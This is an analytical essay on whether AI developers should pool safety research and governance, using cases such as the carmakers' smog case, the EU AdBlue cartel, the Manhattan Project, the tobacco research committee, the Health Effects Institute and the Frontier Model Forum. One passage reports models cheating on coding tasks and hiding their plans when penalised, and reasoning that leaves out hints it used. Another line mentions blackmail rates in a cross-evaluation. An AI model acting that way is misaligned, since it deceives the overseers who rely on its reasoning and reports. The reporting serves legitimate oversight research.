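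In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2009) describes how most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers after a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs. The idea was shown to be correct decades later. His simulations suggested two ways to keep researchers from abandoning such an idea too early: limit what they hear from one another, or give them such strong initial beliefs that a few bad results don't change their minds. A community that does both never settles the question, so too much independence is also a mistake.

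*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) varied the parameters in Zollman's model and found that less communication helped only in a narrow range of cases, when the problem was hard because there were few scientists, each collected little data, and one method was only slightly better than the other. In other cases, more communication brought the group to an answer faster with little or no loss of reliability.

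Safety research may fall within that narrow range, since there are few frontier developers and their tests are noisy. But nobody can measure where it falls, and the simulated scientists are too simple to base a policy on. The more dependable lesson, which other models support, is that a community should keep several options open for a while before settling on one. This is an argument for separate research agendas, not secrecy. In the example above, if all five teams finish their trials and then pool the 50 results, the chance that the new method works in 40% or fewer of them is about 0.3%. Developers can therefore share everything they find, as long as one company's disappointing result doesn't automatically end work at the others.

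### Disagreements in alignment research

Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend, has disagreements of this sort. One concerns sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that these tools had done worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and it gave further basic research on them a lower priority. That same month, Anthropic published research that used a related tool to trace how a model planned a rhyme before writing the line.

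The two companies' researchers also expected different things from interpretability. In April 2025, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, argued in May that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI and should be one layer of defence among several.

If the companies had merged their teams at the start of that year, a director would have had to choose between these views or fund both. The negative result could easily have ended the other programme. That might have saved Anthropic years of work on a dead end, which is the usual argument for merging. But nobody could know from the evidence available in 2025 whether the work was a dead end, so it was useful that both programmes continued and published their findings.

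Developers also study how far they can trust a model's written reasoning. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that reading this reasoning was a good way to catch a model cheating on programming tasks. They also found that penalising the model for writing down its plans to cheat taught it to hide them. A month later, Anthropic researchers gave models hints about the answers and checked whether their written reasoning mentioned the hints they used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so only 25% of the time. Both teams' findings can be true, because a model may need to write out a long plan but not to mention a short hint. A single institute with one set of tests could have found that written reasoning helps catch cheating without finding how often it leaves out a hint the model used.

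In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a joint paper that recommended more work on monitoring AI models' written reasoning and warned that the opportunity to do so was fragile. They reached this shared position while working in separate laboratories.

However, these programmes all study large language models and use overlapping methods. If those methods stop working on systems far more capable than the researchers who study them, every programme could fail at once. The companies' research is therefore probably closer to the 44% case than to the 67% case, and a merger would destroy less variety than the number of companies suggests. A shared body could even add variety by funding approaches that none of its members was pursuing, for instance at universities. It would do this best as an additional funder, with the members keeping their own programmes.

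### Smog and the American carmakers

Pooling can also affect how hard each company tries. In 1953, American carmakers agreed to work together on researching exhaust pollution and how to control it, according to The Pop History Dig. In 1955, they also agreed to license their pollution-control patents to one another. The federal government encouraged the cooperation because car exhaust caused about 60% of the country's air pollution.

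In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. It claimed that they had cooperated to hold pollution control back. TIME's *Autos* described the main allegations:

- The companies had agreed to delay a device that fed unburned gases from the crankcase back into the engine. It cost buyers $5 to $10 and appeared on all cars from the 1963 models, but the department said it could have appeared a year earlier.
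- Executives had falsely claimed that it was "technologically impossible" to fit new exhaust controls to all 1966 models. They fitted them only because outside companies had developed similar equipment.
- The companies had used their patent agreement to limit what they paid outside inventors.

The carmakers denied all of this, and Chrysler said the charges would "inevitably inhibit" the joint work that the government wanted. Their defence was plausible, because sharing patents spreads a good device quickly, and General Motors had let every other company use the crankcase device without charge. But the arrangement also left a company with little to gain from inventing the next device, since it would pay the development costs and its rivals would fit the result to their own cars too.

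The carmakers also had a common interest in moving slowly. Once one of them fits a device, regulators know that the others can too. The first company to act therefore imposes a cost on the rest, and all of them save money if nobody goes first. A committee that meets every few weeks to discuss technical progress is a convenient place to reach an understanding that nobody will.

The case never went to trial. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without bringing an indictment, according to the U.S. District Court's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The companies and the government settled after eight months of negotiation. The court approved the settlement in October 1969, and the Supreme Court upheld it the following March. States, counties and cities had objected because the companies admitted nothing. They wanted either a trial or an admission they could use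 in their own claims for triple damages.

Those claims are weak evidence that the carmakers actually held back a device. In a 1973 ruling in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the judge noted that the plaintiffs had conceded they did not need to prove any specific delay. In 1976, an appeals court dismissed the suits by 22 states and others, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). Few advances had reached new cars by 1969, but companies might have been just as slow on their own, because people who buy cleaner cars breathe the same air as everyone else and so have little reason to pay more for them.

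The original settlement order prohibited the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). After 13 years, the U.S. District Court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) relaxed the order, separating joint research from joint decisions about when to use the results. The companies could now do lawful joint research, but they still could not agree to delay a device, restrict one another's choice of when to install it, or stop one another from filing separate statements with regulators. They also had to send the Justice Department a copy of any agreement to limit publicity about their research or to value an outsider's patents jointly.

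### The diesel agreement in Europe

The European case is stronger evidence because the companies admitted what they had done. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings about a system for cleaning diesel exhaust, according to EU Reporter's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning*. The system injects a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust more thoroughly, but the car then needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

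For about five years, the companies also used their contacts to limit competition. CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*, a reprint of the European Commission's announcement, says that they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car could travel between refills, and reached a common view of how much AdBlue an average car would use. Each company therefore knew that the others would not compete by making exhaust cleaner than the law required, although all of them had the technology to do so.

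On 8 July 2021, the Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW about €373 million, according to La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the arrangement. Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case* notes that the Commission reduced the fines by 20% because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development. Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel* adds that carmakers may still cooperate on environmental goals, provided this isn't a cover for a cartel.

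The Commission told the companies that some of what the engineers had discussed was allowed: they could standardise the AdBlue tank's filler opening, discuss quality standards for AdBlue, and jointly develop the software that controls the dose. Lawful and unlawful subjects came up among people working on the same exhaust system, who could move from one to the other within the same kind of technical conversation. Standardising the filler opening and standardising the tank size both require a common measurement, but the tank size also determines how clean each company's cars can be.

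### Where AI developers could make the same mistake

In Amodei's "race to the top", rivals copy one company's careful practice. A shared body would stop this if its members agreed to introduce safeguards only at the same time, or to do no more than the common standard required. Nobody would have to propose this openly, because members could come to understand that a company which went further would embarrass the rest.

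The table sets out some counterparts.

| What the carmakers did, or allegedly did | A counterpart in AI | Effect on the reason to be first |
|---|---|---|
| Standardise the AdBlue filler opening | Use one format for test results | Little or none |
| Develop dosing software together | Develop testing software together | Small |
| Agree on the size of the tank | Agree on how much monitoring each product will have | Removes it |
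| Agree on a date for fitting a device | Agree on the earliest date for a new safeguard | Removes it |
| Value outsiders' patents together | Agree on what to pay for an outside firm's safety tool | Weakens it for outsiders |

An agreement to pause somewhat resembles these restraints, since it also sets a common date. But a pause delays a risky product until it has a safeguard, whereas the carmakers allegedly delayed the safeguard while they kept selling the product. Any body that works on the pace of AI development should state this distinction and leave every member free to add safeguards before the others do.

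Outside suppliers also need protection. According to the Justice Department, the American carmakers fitted exhaust controls to their 1966 models only after companies outside the industry had developed them. If a shared body became the only customer for safety tools, or chose one tool for all its members, a small company with a better tool might have no buyer.

Companies compete less over work on rare catastrophes because it wins them few customers. Merging their programmes would therefore sacrifice less competition in this area, and joint funding can help more.

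### Rival teams with one funder

Supporters of a merger may reply that a single organisation can pay for competing teams. The best example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. It needed either uranium 235, which is very hard to separate from ordinary uranium, or plutonium, which scientists had only just discovered. In May 1942, the government was supporting five ways of producing bomb material and expected each to cost about $100 million. James Conant, one of the officials in charge, argued that by dropping any of the five, the government might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

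His caution was justified. Scherer reports that the ranking of the methods by apparent promise changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but the project cancelled its centrifuge plant less than a year later.

By the spring of 1944, as Lenfle recounts, none of the project's methods was producing sufficiently enriched uranium. The project had designed a gun-like bomb that fired one piece of material into another, but tests on the first reactor-made plutonium then showed that the plutonium would start to react too early for this design. This left the project with no workable design for a plutonium bomb, and it still lacked enough enriched uranium for the gun design.

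The Manhattan Project recovered from the failure of its first plutonium bomb design because it had kept an alternative in development. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, had kept a small group working on implosion, a very different design in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides. Within two weeks of the failure, he reorganised the laboratory around implosion. The project successfully tested an implosion bomb in July 1945.

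The Manhattan Project's leaders stopped treating the methods of enriching uranium as competitors and linked them together. One plant enriched the uranium slightly, a second enriched it further, and a third brought it to the level needed for a bomb. Separate companies would have found it much harder to combine their processes so quickly. A single funder has this advantage if it has kept funding the rival methods until it needs them.

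That first plant used thermal diffusion, a method the Manhattan Project had rejected at the beginning. The physicist Philip Abelson continued to develop it outside the project, for the Navy, and Oppenheimer did not suggest using it until June 1944. The project's contractor then had 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. If the Manhattan Project had controlled all uranium research, as a fully merged body would control all AI safety research, Abelson's work might have ended in 1942.

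Internal rivalry survived in the Manhattan Project partly because its funder, the US government, feared delay more than waste. American leaders thought Germany might build a bomb first, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said that time mattered more than money. Lenfle thinks that with more time, the project's managers would probably have done basic research before building anything. A consortium of AI companies has no single funder with that much to lose, and the expense of having two teams work on the same problem will come up in every budget.

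Rivalry also lasts longer when the competing teams belong to different organisations. In the 1990s, the US Air Force had two full-scale prototypes built for competitive evaluation before it chose the F-22 fighter, and the military did the same for the F-35. The builders served one customer, but they were separate companies and only one could win the main contract. Two departments with the same director have less reason to expose each other's mistakes, particularly if the director has already stated a preference.

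A shared AI safety institute could copy these conditions by giving each team a budget for several years, letting the teams publish without one another's approval, and choosing between approaches only after a test they had agreed on in advance. It could also reserve some money for ideas that most of its advisers think will fail. The institute would need far more money than the FMF has. Its members should remain free to fund work it rejects, because no internal rules would have kept thermal diffusion research going as reliably as the Navy's separate budget did.

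## Who controls a jointly funded research body

Even if a shared institute protected rival teams, its funders could still shape what the public learns from it, without falsifying anything and perhaps without intending to.

### How funders shape honest research

The simplest way for funders to control the research is to choose the questions. A fund might pay for twenty sound studies of how criminals misuse AI models and none of how companies decide when to release those models. Every published result would be true, but readers would think that criminals were the only problem.

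Hiring can also shape a research body's conclusions. Suppose half the researchers in a field think that deceptive models are an urgent danger and half do not. A director who hires only from the second group never has to tell anyone what to conclude, and may honestly believe that these are the better scientists.

Control of access matters more in AI than in most fields. Anyone with the right instruments can measure a city's air quality, but only the developer can let a researcher examine an unreleased model. Frontier companies largely decide who tests their models, and they can influence the results without refusing anyone access. They can offer an older version, allow too little time, or invite back only the testers whose last report contained little criticism.

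Funders may also control publication. Suppose a safeguard works in seven of ten tests. If a funder keeps the three failures private, the public sees seven successes out of seven. Delaying a result can be almost as effective as withholding it, because a warning about a model is of little use once a newer model has replaced it.

Grants usually last a few years, so researchers have to think about the next one. Even if a funder never threatens them, they can see that publishing an unwelcome finding could cost them funding. If it lowers the chance of renewing a $500,000 grant from 80% to 60%, the expected loss is $100,000.

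Funders can put the same pressure on a whole organisation by threatening to leave. If the FMF's six members paid equal shares of its $3 million a year, one departure would cost it $500,000. The FMF would also lose the departing member's experts and incident reports, which would probably hurt it more than losing the money.

### The tobacco companies' research committee

Cigarette companies used several of these methods for decades. In 1953, the presidents of five manufacturers met to plan a joint response to public concern about the health risks of smoking. According to the Department of Justice's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a brief that summarises the findings of a later trial, they agreed that none would seek an advantage by suggesting its cigarettes were less risky than the others'.

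In January 1954, the tobacco companies published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in newspapers across the country. They promised to fund objective research by scientists "of unimpeachable integrity and national repute". The Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, was supposed to carry out that promise. By then, the companies had documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke.

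The committee had a scientific advisory board and gave grants to outside scientists, but the choice of research topics was a problem. In 1958, the cigarette company Liggett & Myers complained in a document that almost none of the projects the board supported directly concerned smoking and lung cancer, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. In 1963, Covington & Burling, a law firm that worked for the industry, described most of the research as "diffuse and of a broad, basic nature" and not designed to test the case against cigarettes. Even if the research was honest, the grants helped the companies, which could point to it while telling smokers that the link with cancer was an open question.

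Company lawyers used the Council and a set of special accounts to direct research that they expected to produce favourable results. The companies then cited the scientists as disinterested, without mentioning who had paid them. The European Environment Agency lists other industry strategies, including suppressing unfavourable research and changing the standards for scientific research. Changing the standards would be easier in a body that both funded research and decided what counted as good evidence, which is a reason to keep those functions separate.

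After a nine-month trial, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (Kessler, 2006) that the companies had deceived the public about the effects of smoking for more than 50 years. She called the research committee "a sophisticated public relations vehicle". On appeal, the companies disputed her legal reasoning but none of her findings of fact. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA* (2009), the appeals court upheld the companies' liability but not that of the Council, which had disbanded.

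Courts were slow to reach this conclusion. The committee had existed for 34 years by 1988, when another judge, Lee Sarokin, called it "nothing but a hoax created for public relations purposes", as SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research* reports. Much of the evidence at Kessler's trial came from the companies' internal documents, which ordinary readers of the committee's research could not have seen.

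Unlike cigarette companies, AI developers say publicly that their products could be dangerous, and their own staff publish unflattering results, such as the blackmail rates in the 2025 cross-evaluation. A cigarette company had little to gain from any honest finding about cancer, but an AI developer can often fix a fault that researchers discover. Still, all developers would prefer to hear that they can manage a danger without delaying a release, so a body that they alone control is least trustworthy on that question.

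### The Health Effects Institute

In 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the vehicle industry set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to study how exhaust and other pollution affect health. The government had settled its smog case against the carmakers only eleven years earlier, and neither side had much reason to trust research that the other paid for. The founders adopted rules to deal with this, which the Health Effects Institute describes as follows:

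- EPA and vehicle makers contribute balanced core funding.
- The head of EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on the members of the board.
- The board appoints a research committee without the sponsors' approval, and this committee chooses all projects by competition.
- A separate review committee, also appointed without the sponsors' approval, examines every result.
- HEI publishes all results, positive and negative, with the review committee's commentary.

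Each rule limits one or more of the ways funders could influence the research. The research committee keeps sponsors from picking the questions and the scientists, and the review committee checks studies it did not choose. The duty to publish prevents a sponsor from suppressing results. According to EPA, HEI's charter also requires it to give its results to the public and to interested government agencies.

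Balanced funding weakens any one company's threat to leave. Heierbacher (2010), in *Health Effects Institute (United States)*, reports that EPA and industry each provide half of the core funds. If the 24 vehicle and engine makers paying in 1986 had split industry's half equally, each would have provided about 2% of the core funds. EPA paid the other half by itself and could do far more damage by leaving, so the arrangement protects HEI less from the government than from any one company.

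HEI's best-known test was its reanalysis of the Six Cities study. In 1993, Harvard researchers reported that the death rate in the most polluted of six American cities was 26% higher than in the least polluted, after they adjusted for smoking and other differences between residents. EPA relied partly on this finding when it set new limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups disputed the result and demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality.

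Harvard agreed to give the data to HEI, which chose an outside team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team checked the data against the original records, repeated the calculation and tried other explanations for the difference. In 2000, it reported a figure of 28%, almost the same as the original. It also found a stronger effect among people with less education, which the first study had not shown.

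Vehicle makers had helped fund HEI, which confirmed a result their industry disliked. If they had controlled HEI, they could have declined the project, chosen a team hostile to the original study, or kept the report private. However, the result suited EPA, the other main funder. The case shows that HEI can disappoint one sponsor, but a finding that both disliked would be a harder test.

The case is also useful because the dispute concerned confidential data. AI developers keep their models confidential, as Harvard did its records, though for commercial as well as ethical reasons. A body that both sides trust can examine such material and publish its conclusions without releasing the material.

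Independence of this kind isn't very expensive. EPA awarded HEI $25 million for 2015–2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). If vehicle makers matched that, HEI had about $50 million in core funding for the whole period. But *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review by Congress's auditors, GAO, found that HEI had completed only four of its 49 research projects six years after its founding. Frontier AI models can become obsolete within months, so an AI version would need a much faster review, perhaps with a short public report first and a full commentary later.

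HEI and the tobacco committee both had reputable outside scientists as advisers, so the advisers' reputations don't explain the difference between the two bodies. The tobacco committee had no sponsor that would lose from a biased answer. HEI is sponsored by both EPA and the vehicle makers, and each would object to a result biased in the other's favor. The other rules give those objections some force, since a sponsor can compare the published result with the reviewers' comments.

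AI has no obvious equivalent of the EPA. A government that wants its country's companies to win a race may share their reluctance to find problems, so its money would not automatically balance the companies' money. The other funder should stand to lose if the research is wrong. Insurers that pay for accidents and banks that depend on AI models might be better candidates, although they would care less about harm to people who are not their customers.

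### Why Access Now left Partnership on AI

PAI has mixed income and an evenly split board, so it comes closer to HEI's balance than the FMF does. The digital rights group Access Now, one of PAI's nonprofit members, was still not satisfied with PAI's balance.

When Access Now joined the Partnership on AI (PAI), it hoped to help set evidence-based policies, according to its *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*. It also warned that ethical principles could only be a first step towards binding safeguards. It resigned about a year later, in October 2020. In its resignation letter, it complained of an "increasingly smaller role for civil society" and wrote that it had not seen PAI change the attitude of member companies. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other technologies that allow mass surveillance, and recognised that PAI's work would not match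 that position.

PAI's executive director, Terah Lyons, answered that changing an industry takes time and that PAI had done only two years of programme work, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*. She said companies had already made some small changes, such as Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a PAI project on detecting deepfakes. She also pointed to work on fairness and transparency but would not name the companies involved, so outsiders could not check that claim. She said PAI had stayed out of the facial recognition debate because it chose subjects case by case, based on where it could have the most effect.

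Amazon and Microsoft, both PAI members, were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition. Other members, including the American Civil Liberties Union, had campaigned to ban it. More than half of PAI's members were nonprofit or civic groups, but their majority gave them little power because PAI tried to reach consensus. A consensus rule lets a determined minority stop the organisation from taking a position, which protects the status quo even if nobody acts in bad faith.

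Access Now's letter does not accuse any company of blocking or rewriting research, so it is better evidence that PAI had little influence over its corporate members than that they controlled it. The gap in PAI's research is more suggestive of corporate control. According to VentureBeat, Lyons said PAI had produced no research on how AI concentrates power in technology companies. A congressional subcommittee had just concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, all PAI supporters, were monopolies. PAI may have had innocent reasons for leaving the subject alone, and it did have a programme on sharing AI's economic benefits, but dependence on those companies could also explain the gap.

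PAI rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a policy paper. If it had published the drafts and each member's objections, readers could have seen whether companies had weakened a recommendation or whether the nonprofits had disagreed among themselves.

### The AI Safety Fund

Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) both fund it and fill its board, and it makes no attempt to balance their influence. Four of the six directors it listed in December 2025 had jobs in policy or public affairs. In 2023, the FMF promised an advisory board with "a range of perspectives and expertise" in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, but its current account of its governance mentions only the executive director and the board of member representatives.

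A trade association can reasonably answer to its members. That is harder to defend when it also pays outsiders to find faults in its members' products, as the FMF now does through the AI Safety Fund.

The fund started in October 2023 with more than $10 million and has since grown to $12 million. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed, as did the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt (later through Schmidt Sciences) and Jaan Tallinn. The four philanthropic donors don't sell AI models, though Schmidt used to run Google and Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic.

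At first, the nonprofit Meridian Institute ran the fund, with advice from a committee of independent experts, company experts and experienced grantmakers. It also planned to draw on the expertise of the FMF's members (Meridian Institute, *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund*, 2023). Developers could therefore advise the fund from the beginning, but they did not manage its money.

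In the first round, 12 recipients shared $4 million. The fund approached these researchers itself and paid only for work on models that companies had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This restriction helps because researchers can usually study a released model without special permission from its developer, but it also means their findings come too late to influence the release.

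Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the FMF took over managing the AI Safety Fund. The fund's transition notice listed as advantages the FMF's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to align research with emerging safety priorities. That connection could help researchers choose useful problems and get access to models, but it also gives the companies more influence over the fund's priorities. Researchers who had applied in late 2024, when the fund had an independent manager, received their answers a year later from the FMF, the developers' trade association.

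The second round was more open. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported that 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, had won a total of more than $5 million. Several could produce results that developers would dislike. FAR.AI is measuring how far models' safeguards lag behind attackers, and Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme. None of the 11 titles concerns how companies make release decisions or whether they keep their safety promises. That is unsurprising in a fund for technical research, but no other part of the FMF studies those questions independently either.

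In a small field, a research group can depend on the same company in more than one way. Apollo has a grant from a fund that OpenAI helped pay for, and OpenAI has also chosen it to evaluate unreleased models. A frank report about OpenAI could put both relationships at risk. Apollo may well write it anyway, but HEI's rules exist so that researchers don't have to take that kind of risk.

The fund has partly kept its promise to make its results public. Developers, regulators and academic researchers can use SecureBio's virology test. Another recipient, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 questions to measure whether models could help someone misuse dangerous bacteria. In June 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* said that releasing the questions depended on a review of whether they could help attackers, and the annual report repeated this in December.

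There is a good reason for that review, and it also explains why a shared AI body can't simply copy HEI's duty to publish. The details of a biological test might help a criminal, a risk that air-pollution studies don't carry. A better rule would be to publish the existence and main conclusion of every study, and let people whom the developers did not choose decide which details to withhold.

The FMF tried something similar with a trial it funded jointly with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. Novices attempted a laboratory procedure with either an AI model or only the internet. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts was to review the results and decide whether and when to publish them. This takes the decision away from the member companies if they don't also appoint the board, but the announcement leaves out who appoints it.

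The table compares the fund with the two older bodies.

| | Tobacco committee | HEI | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Cigarette companies | EPA and vehicle makers, in balance | Four developers and four philanthropic donors |
| Who manages it | The industry | A board acceptable to both sides | Meridian, then the FMF from 2025 |
| Who chooses the research | Advisory board; lawyers for some projects | Independent committee | At first Meridian, with outside and company advisers |
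| Separate review of all results | No | Yes | No such rule announced |
| Publication | No duty to publish everything | All results | Promised, with review of sensitive material |

The fund's purpose is much closer to HEI's than to the tobacco committee's, and nothing in its record suggests deception. But its rules have moved in the wrong direction, because it replaced an independent manager with one that developers control. After the two rounds of grants, at most about $2.8 million of the $12 million remains, and the FMF plans to spend it on narrow projects that address urgent problems.

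HEI's rules would not secure evaluators' access to AI models. HEI did not need rules for access, because EPA and vehicle makers could not stop a scientist from measuring the air. A shared AI body would need a contract in which every member grants the same access to any evaluator that an independent committee selects. Pooling under such a contract would make evaluators more independent, because a developer would have to break an agreement with its rivals to exclude a critical evaluator, whereas a developer that hires its own evaluator can decline to renew the contract.

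### One target or many dependants

Critics of consolidation worry about capture, in which the interests that a body is supposed to check come to control it. If five research bodies merged, a company that wanted to influence them would have to win over one board instead of five. Researchers who fell out with that board would have no other body to join.

This argument assumes that the five bodies have different sources of money. The tobacco companies had a network of organisations: the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute, the Center for Indoor Air Research, and several international groups. One of them, Indoor Air International, presented itself as a learned society, although two tobacco companies funded it and an industry law firm ran it. A reader who saw several of these groups reach the same conclusion might have thought that independent experts agreed. HEI, by contrast,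 is a single institute that contradicted half of its funders.

Suppose a poorly protected body has a 50% chance of suppressing a finding that its funder dislikes. If three such bodies study the same question and decide independently, the chance that all three suppress the finding is 12.5%. If one donor funds all three, the chance could be close to 50%. A single body with strong rules might suppress the finding only 10% of the time, which is slightly better than three weak but independent bodies. If three bodies had both separate donors and strong rules, the chance would fall to 0.1%.

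AI safety researchers outside the companies also share large donors. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* lists six awards from June 2025 totalling about $15.3 million, more than the AI Safety Fund has raised in total. The recipients include the University of California, Berkeley, the Center for a New American Security and GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy. A change of priorities at one foundation could affect all of them at once, although they are separate organisations and some have many other sources of income.

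Unlike a developer, a foundation doesn't lose sales when researchers find a dangerous flaw. But it may have firm views about which dangers matter, and small organisations that rely on its funding have a reason to share them. Merging these organisations would not reduce their dependence if the merged body still had the same main donor. Adding several donors with different interests would help, whether or not the organisations merged.

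Consolidation is therefore most dangerous when it absorbs independently funded bodies. Merging two organisations that the same developers already pay for would sacrifice little independence, and could add some if the new body adopted HEI's rules. Unless the founders first changed the FMF's governance, merging PAI into it would be worse, because a board that includes nonprofit directors would give way to one that the companies control.

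Each organisation could help show how much the number of bodies matters by publishing the share of its income from its largest donor, along with any grant or access agreement that ended soon after it reported something unwelcome. The case for merging small bodies into a larger one with several funders is stronger if they often get most of their money from one donor and soften their reports to keep it, and weaker if they regularly criticise their main donors and still get new grants.

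Researchers could also compare results directly by giving the same released model to groups with different funders, and registering the planned tests in advance so that nobody could leave out embarrassing results. If groups funded by developers consistently reported fewer or milder problems, funding from other sources would be essential. If they reported the same problems, the remaining danger would be that they had left important questions unstudied. The AI Safety Fund could help identify such gaps by publishing the subjects of the proposals it rejected, since the 11 it accepted do not show what it turned down.

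## The planned standards authority and the record of industry self-regulation

Besides publishing honest findings, as a research institute does, a standards body must get companies to act on them, including those that fund it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to do this through the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The results of self-regulation in other industries have varied widely.

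### Hassabis's proposal

The idea behind SAFA comes from Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind. On 14 July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called on the United States to set up a body that would test the most capable models before their release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that members' fees fund FINRA, which answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

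Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, and testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the rules would cover every frontier model, open or closed, from any country. Independent experts would hold most of the board seats, and people from industry, government and the open-source community would hold the rest. If the dangers grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown across the industry.

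Accounts differ on the length of the review. Axios reports that developers would share a model up to 30 days before release, while Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, says they would submit it at least 30 days before. Under the Axios version, a developer could comply by handing over a model the day before launch. Kahn adds that the body would set the benchmarks used to decide which models count as frontier, and would encourage developers to publish their test results, protect their systems from attack and fund safety research.

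Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the body's funding, since good testers are expensive and large-scale tests need a lot of computing power. He hoped the body would be working by the end of 2026.

Developers had a practical reason to like the idea. In June, the US government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch its GPT-5.6 model only to partners that the government had vetted. With a standing body and published tests, both companies would at least have known in advance what they had to do.

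### How the plan lost its government overseer

The heads of the three companies wanted different kinds of oversight. Amodei had asked for a federal agency like the aviation regulator, with the power from its first day to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Altman preferred a US-led international forum that would certify countries as well as companies. Hassabis's plan required the least from the government at the start, which probably made it the easiest for the Trump administration to consider.

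Within days, Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Officials later circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

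According to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Elon Musk stalled one plan for an industry-funded regulator by raising their concerns with President Trump. In July, Musk had publicly called Hassabis's proposal "a thoughtful framework overall". His praise for the idea evidently did not mean he would accept it once the government was about to act on it.

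The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that they should agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in further, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The three companies were already in talks, which The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* dates to before Amodei's essay of 12 September. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The name SAFA and the plan to go ahead without federal oversight became public nine days later.

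None of the three companies appears to have announced a launch by 4 December 2026. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind. He has said he will spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

In the meantime, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have joined Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX in an accord with the White House. On 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A day later, executives from several of the same companies launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace. The National notes that the principles' backers did not design them to shape any future regulation.

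The accord affects SAFA more than the principles do. It includes Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives opposed the earlier plan, and under it developers will choose auditors before SAFA exists to certify any. If those auditors are lenient, SAFA would have to begin by telling its own founders that the auditors they chose were unsuitable.

### What SAFA would do and what is undecided

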